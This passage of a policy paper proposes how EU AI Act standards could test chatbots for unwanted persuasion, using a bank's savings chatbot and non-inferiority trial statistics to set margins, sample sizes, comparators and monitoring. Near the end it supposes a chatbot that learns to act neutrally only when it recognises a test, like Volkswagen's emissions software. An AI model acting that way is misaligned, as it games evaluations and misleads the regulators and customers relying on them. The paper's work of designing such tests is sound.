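The participants should resemble the product's future users and should not have already decided. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers trials meant to show that one treatment is no worse than another, or about the same. For some of these trials, it lets researchers choose patients in whom a difference would be easier to detect. For the bank, these would be customers who haven't decided what to do with their savings. If half the participants have already decided and don't shift, while the other half shift by 6 points, the average shift is 3 points and the chatbot stays within a 5-point limit.

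Vulnerable groups need samples of their own. In a trial with 310 people per arm, perhaps 31 in each arm are over 75. Even if their measured shift were zero, the true shift could be as high as 10 points. The drafters can't require a full-sized sample of every vulnerable group, so the product should determine which groups are sampled. A bank's product should be tested on older customers and people in debt, and a homework tutor on children.

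### The comparator

If the test compares talking to the chatbot with having no conversation, it will count against the bank any customers who chose its fund only because they learned it existed. The bank's own sales staff could be the comparator instead, but then the chatbot can pass even if it is as pushy as they are.

Even if a test required a chatbot to be no more persuasive than an independent human adviser, a provider could pass it by making the chatbot's replies slower and shorter, without making its advice any less one-sided. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that AI's advantage over expert persuaders came from how quickly it could deliver large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

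A neutral guide to saving, like those that public consumer bodies publish, seems best, because it gives customers the same basic facts without promoting a product. In their health task, Akbulut and colleagues introduced the information cards as reviews from focus groups, and they think this may have made the cards unusually convincing. That would make the model look less persuasive by comparison. The standard should supply the text of the guide, because a bank that wrote its own could get the same result by praising its fund.

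The testers also need to check that the trial can detect a shift. A carelessly run trial, with bored participants and muddled questions, produces random answers that make the groups look alike. In most trials this hurts the company, because it hides the benefit the company wants to show, but here it would help the bank. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity", and warns that without it two treatments look more similar than they are. The testers can guard against this by adding a third group, who talk with a version of the chatbot instructed to sell the fund. If the trial detects no shift in this group, nobody should trust its result for the ordinary version. About 95 people per group are enough to detect a 9-point shift.

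### Length of use

The trial should last as long as people use the product, which the provider can check in its records. For the bank, one conversation and a second rating a month later may be realistic, but a single-evening trial of a companion app would be almost worthless. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people in which emotional conversations with AI improved mood immediately but had no long-term benefit. A one-day test would have made those conversations look much more beneficial.

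People don't drop out of long trials at random. Some customers might buy the fund after the first chat and never come back. If the testers analysed only those who completed every session, they would leave out people the chatbot had persuaded. Under the draft medical guideline, researchers should generally analyse everyone they randomly assigned, including those who drop out.

### The margin

The margin is the largest unwanted shift the test allows. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, a paper on trial design, recommends using the smallest difference that expert clinicians and patients consider important. Few people could say whether 2 points on a rating scale are important, so the drafters would have to convert points into money.

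Suppose the bank's past data show one extra purchase per 100 customers for every 5-point shift. If 200,000 customers use the chatbot, a 5-point shift means 2,000 extra purchases, and a 2-point shift means 800. If the fund charges each buyer €300 a year more than a similar fund elsewhere, customers lose €600,000 a year in the first case and €240,000 in the second. People will disagree about which loss is tolerable, but they will have concrete amounts to discuss.

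The margins usually used in medicine would be too wide for this test. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 0.35 standard deviations for outcomes measured on a scale. If customers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is almost 9 points. In the large study of political persuasion, models instructed to persuade moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The two scales measure different things, but a bank's chatbot could apparently pass while being nearly as persuasive as a model instructed to persuade.

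Medical researchers also often fail to explain their margins. *Non-inferiority trials* reviewed 168 articles in major journals and found a justification in only 45%. The European Medicines Agency wants the trial plan to justify the margin, and it has two rules that a chatbot standard could copy. A company that can't run a large enough trial must not pick an "arbitrary achievable margin" and should admit that it can't show what it wanted to. It also can't justify planning a wider margin by saying that it expects the product to have other advantages. The bank therefore couldn't justify a margin of 5 points instead of 2 by saying that its chatbot is free and available at night.

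### The decision rule and the number of people

Every trial gives an estimate and a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true effect. The chatbot passes if the upper end of this range is below the margin.

A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough. With 30 people per group, the bank might measure a 6-point shift towards its fund that isn't statistically significant, even though the true shift could be nearly 17 points. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* found that seven of 16 articles claimed the service was no worse because they had tested for a difference and found no significant one.

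The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × SD² × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ margin²

SD is the standard deviation, here 25. The value of z₁ is 1.645 if the testers accept a 5% chance of passing a chatbot whose true shift equals the margin. The value of z₂ is 0.842 if they want an 80% chance (the trial's power) of passing a chatbot that has no effect. For a 2-point margin, n = 2 × 625 × 6.18 ÷ 4, or about 1,930.

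Participants can also rate the fund before the conversation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the first predicts 64% of the variation in the second (0.8²), so the testers need only 36% as many people.

| Margin | 5% error rate | 5%, with earlier rating | 2.5% error rate | 2.5%, with earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,930 | 700 | 2,450 | 880 |
| 5 points | 310 | 110 | 390 | 140 |

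A standard would have to specify the error rate, because a "95% confidence interval" can be one-sided or two-sided. In simulations, *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* found an error rate of about 5% with one-sided intervals and 2.5% with two-sided ones. The European Medicines Agency normally expects two-sided intervals. Among bad chatbots right at the test's margin, about one in 20 would pass by luck with a one-sided interval, and one in 40 with a two-sided one.

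With 700 people per group and the earlier rating, the upper end of the one-sided interval is about 1.3 points above the estimate. A measured shift of 0.5 points would therefore pass the 2-point margin, and a shift of 1 point would fail.

These sample sizes assume that the chatbot has no effect. If it shifts customers by 1 point, the test needs about 2,800 people per group to give it an 80% chance of passing the 2-point margin, even if the test uses the earlier rating. Because larger tests cost more, a provider has a financial reason to aim for zero effect instead of just under the limit.

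*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people on financial and emotional decisions. In the bank's case, a trial of that size with two equal groups and no earlier rating would support a margin no tighter than about 8 points, so a study large enough to find a strong effect can still be much too small to rule out a weak one.

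### Agreement between laboratories, and new versions

A second laboratory should be able to repeat the trial and reach the same verdict. Tadepalli describes an analysis of seven studies of AI persuasion whose results varied widely, mostly because of differences in the model, the topic, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. This is fairly encouraging, because a written protocol can specify all three, along with the recruitment, the wording of the questions and the version of the chatbot.

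The drafters could check the protocol by sending the same chatbots, some neutral and some pushy, to several laboratories. Suppose the laboratories' results differed with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of sampling error. With 700 people per group, even a measured shift of zero would then fail a 2-point margin, and recruiting more people at one laboratory would reduce only the sampling error. Article 15(2) of the AI Act gives the Commission a reason to support such a comparison. It requires the Commission to encourage measurement methods in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, which specialise in making measurements agree.

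The standard also has to specify which changes require a new trial. These should include a new underlying model, new instructions about the bank's products, memory of earlier chats, and a new group of customers, but not a corrected spelling mistake. For smaller changes, the provider could run an automated test and repeat the human trial only if the score moved by more than a set amount. The provider should compare each version with the last one tested on people, not with the previous update. Otherwise, five updates that each add half a point could add up to 2.5 points without triggering a trial.

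### Rare, severe harm

An average shift is the wrong measure for something that happens to one user in thousands, such as a customer investing the money she needs for rent. If the true rate is p per conversation, the chance of seeing no case in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

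After 30,000 conversations without a case of harm, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with a million conversations a day could still harm 100 people daily.

A chatbot trial can easily break the conditions the rule depends on. If the grader notices only half the cases, the limit doubles to 1 in 5,000. And 30,000 conversations from 1,000 people are not independent, because the same vulnerable person may have 30 of them. If we count people instead of conversations, the limit is 3 in 1,000. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations, could at best have ruled out a harm that affects more than about 1 person in 2,300.

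Testers can easily generate 30,000 conversations with simulated users, but the limit then applies only to simulated users. Testers may have to accept that no affordable trial before release can show that severe harm is rare enough.

### A screen, a trial and monitoring

Gausen ranks five ways to test influence, from least to most complex and costly: checking whether a model refuses to influence people, conversations with simulated users, attacks by experts, monitoring of real use, and randomised trials. A standard could combine three of them.

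| Stage | When | What the bank does | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated screen | At every update | Runs 1,000 conversations with simulated customers | Whether to fix something or run a new trial |
| Human trial | Before release and after major changes | Compares 700 people per group | Whether the chatbot passes |
| Monitoring | All the time | Gives a random tenth of customers the neutral guide instead | Whether the pass still holds |

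Failing the screen should stop a release, but passing it shouldn't count as evidence of safety, because simulated users predict real people poorly. In Akbulut et al., the model used more manipulative tactics in synthetic dialogues than with real participants. A screen that exaggerates a problem is tolerable because a human trial can correct the error.

The monitoring stage can use actual purchases. If 5% of customers normally buy the fund and the chatbot doesn't change that rate, a comparison of 180,000 chatbot users with 20,000 readers of the guide has an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 0.4 percentage points. Under the bank's own conversion, a rise of that size corresponds to a 2-point shift in ratings. Tadepalli doubts that persuasion in the laboratory carries over to the world, and this comparison would test this for one product.

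### Who decides, and who takes the risk

One objection is that a committee of engineers should not decide which influence is unwanted. This matters less in the bank example, because hardly anyone would defend a hidden push towards the adviser's own product. For a chatbot that informs voters, the standard could set the same limit in both directions, so nobody has to choose a side. The European Commission also requires CEN and CENELEC to report on how they helped civil society groups and small companies take part, and considers it important for public authorities to participate at every stage. The committee could specify how to measure the shift and let those authorities set the margin.

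That division doesn't resolve every case. If a health chatbot makes people more willing to get vaccinated, the trial can measure the change but can't show whether a regulator should limit it. Where people disagree about the goal, a standard can at most require the provider to publish the measured effect.

Exposing people to influence to measure it also raises an ethical problem. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the funds and supplements. They also worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants understood what was fictional. The bank could do the same. The people who talk with the deliberately pushy version face the most risk, which is a reason to keep that group small. Costello and colleagues reversed the false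 beliefs their model had created, which is reassuring about short trials.

If the bank skips the trial, it exposes 200,000 customers to an untested chatbot without debriefing them. But that doesn't justify every trial. It would be wrong to recruit suicidal people to find out whether a companion app makes them worse, so testers would have to rely on simulated users before release and close monitoring afterwards. Harmless stakes also weaken the evidence, because someone dividing imaginary money may be easier to persuade than someone dividing her savings.

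### Updates, gaming and cost

Models change every few months, so the version tested in a trial may no longer exist. This is less of a problem for single conversations, because a developer can fit those human trials into its release schedule. Google, for example, published results from the DeepMind team's manipulation studies when it released Gemini 3 Pro. A month-long trial is much harder to fit between updates, and evidence about effects that take a year to appear will always come from an older version. The provider can still use the rules for new trials to limit how much the current version differs from the tested one.

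A provider might also train its chatbot to pass the test. If the chatbot learns to be neutral about the bank's fund everywhere, the test has worked. But it might learn to be neutral only when it recognises the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only when their software recognised an emissions test. A model could learn this without anyone intending it. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts and keeping some scenarios secret, but they can't rule recognition out, so monitoring real purchases is essential. If ratings don't change in the trial but purchases rise among real users, the difference needs to be explained.

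The cost depends mostly on the length of the trial. If each participant costs €5, two groups of 700 cost €7,000, which any bank can afford. A month-long trial with 3,500 people at €50 each costs €175,000, which could ruin a small developer. The European Commission wants the standards to take account of small companies' costs. Several small companies could share a comparator group if they tested at the same time with similar users. Small companies shouldn't get a wider margin, because a misled customer loses the same amount whatever the company's size.

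### Whether the method is mature enough

The standards have to reflect the "state of the art", meaning accepted good practice. The European Commission wrote that this term "does not necessarily imply" experimental research, so drafters may leave experimental methods out, but the wording does not forbid including them. It therefore doesn't support the most serious legal objection to persuasion trials, which is that they are too experimental to count as state of the art.

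The statistical part of the test is established. Researchers have used margins in drug trials for decades, and the European Medicines Agency's draft replaces guidance from 2000 and 2005. The persuasion part is newer, but the AI Security Institute alone has run dozens of studies.

Some evidence also supports the provider's side. Akbulut and colleagues describe standards for evaluating harmful manipulation as "still nascent", and researchers have no common protocol that several laboratories have tried on the same chatbots. Requiring accepted good practice is also somewhat circular, since companies rarely adopt an expensive test before someone requires it.

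The trial does well on the Commission's other demand, for objectively verifiable criteria. An outsider with the data can recompute the confidence interval and check it against a margin the provider registered in advance. Everyone who does this correctly will get the same answer, whereas graders judging whether a reply was manipulative may disagree.

A trial that covers one conversation and uses a rating as its outcome therefore seems ready for a standard, once several laboratories have compared results. Trials of dependence over months are not ready, and neither is replacing people with simulated users. The drafters could require the single-conversation trial and ask providers only to report on the others.

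### A clause under accuracy or a requirement under risk management

The drafters could put the test in either of two standards, each with its own legal basis.

| | Accuracy | Risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 15(1) and (3), and section 2.6 of the Commission's request | Article 9(2), (5), (6) and (8), and section 2.1 of the request |
| Why a pushy chatbot fails | It doesn't give the impartial advice it was designed to give | It poses an unacceptable risk to customers |
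| How a provider might escape | By describing the task as promoting the bank's products | By arguing that the harm doesn't count, or by choosing a high limit |
| State of the draft | Work began in August 2026 | Public Enquiry began in May 2026 |

The case for covering persuasion under accuracy standards rests on the European Commission's task-based definition of accuracy. The Commission also asks for tools and metrics "specific to certain AI systems" where justified, which would allow a clause on systems that give advice. The bank would then have to declare the result in its instructions for use. But if the bank says it built the chatbot to help customers discover its products, a shift towards the fund counts as a success under that definition.

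Risk management avoids that problem because a risk counts regardless of what the provider intended. A 2-point margin with a 5% error rate is almost exactly the kind of threshold that providers must set before testing. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9* also requires them to evaluate risks that emerge from data collected after sale, which gives the monitoring stage a legal basis. Companies that must already manage risks internally under other EU law, such as banks, may combine those procedures with the ones in Article 9.

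This route has two weaknesses. Overpaying €300 a year in fees may not count as a harm under Article 9, and the bank could choose a margin of 9 points unless the standard or an authority set a limit. Under either route, the bank could argue that only its credit assessments are high-risk and that the advice needs no test.

On balance, the main requirement fits better in the risk management standard, which can cover effects that no provider would list as its chatbot's task. The accuracy standard can add a metric for systems whose stated task is impartial advice. A cross-reference alone wouldn't be enough, though, because under the Commission's request, a clause that only refers to another standard can't claim to cover the legal requirement addressed there. The accuracy standard would need its own technical content, such as the outcome, the comparator and the rule for declaring the result.

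The timetable, however, favors putting the measurement method in the accuracy standard. The drafters could still add it to the current draft and have the risk management standard require its use later, whereas a new test in the risk management standard might have to wait for that standard's next version.
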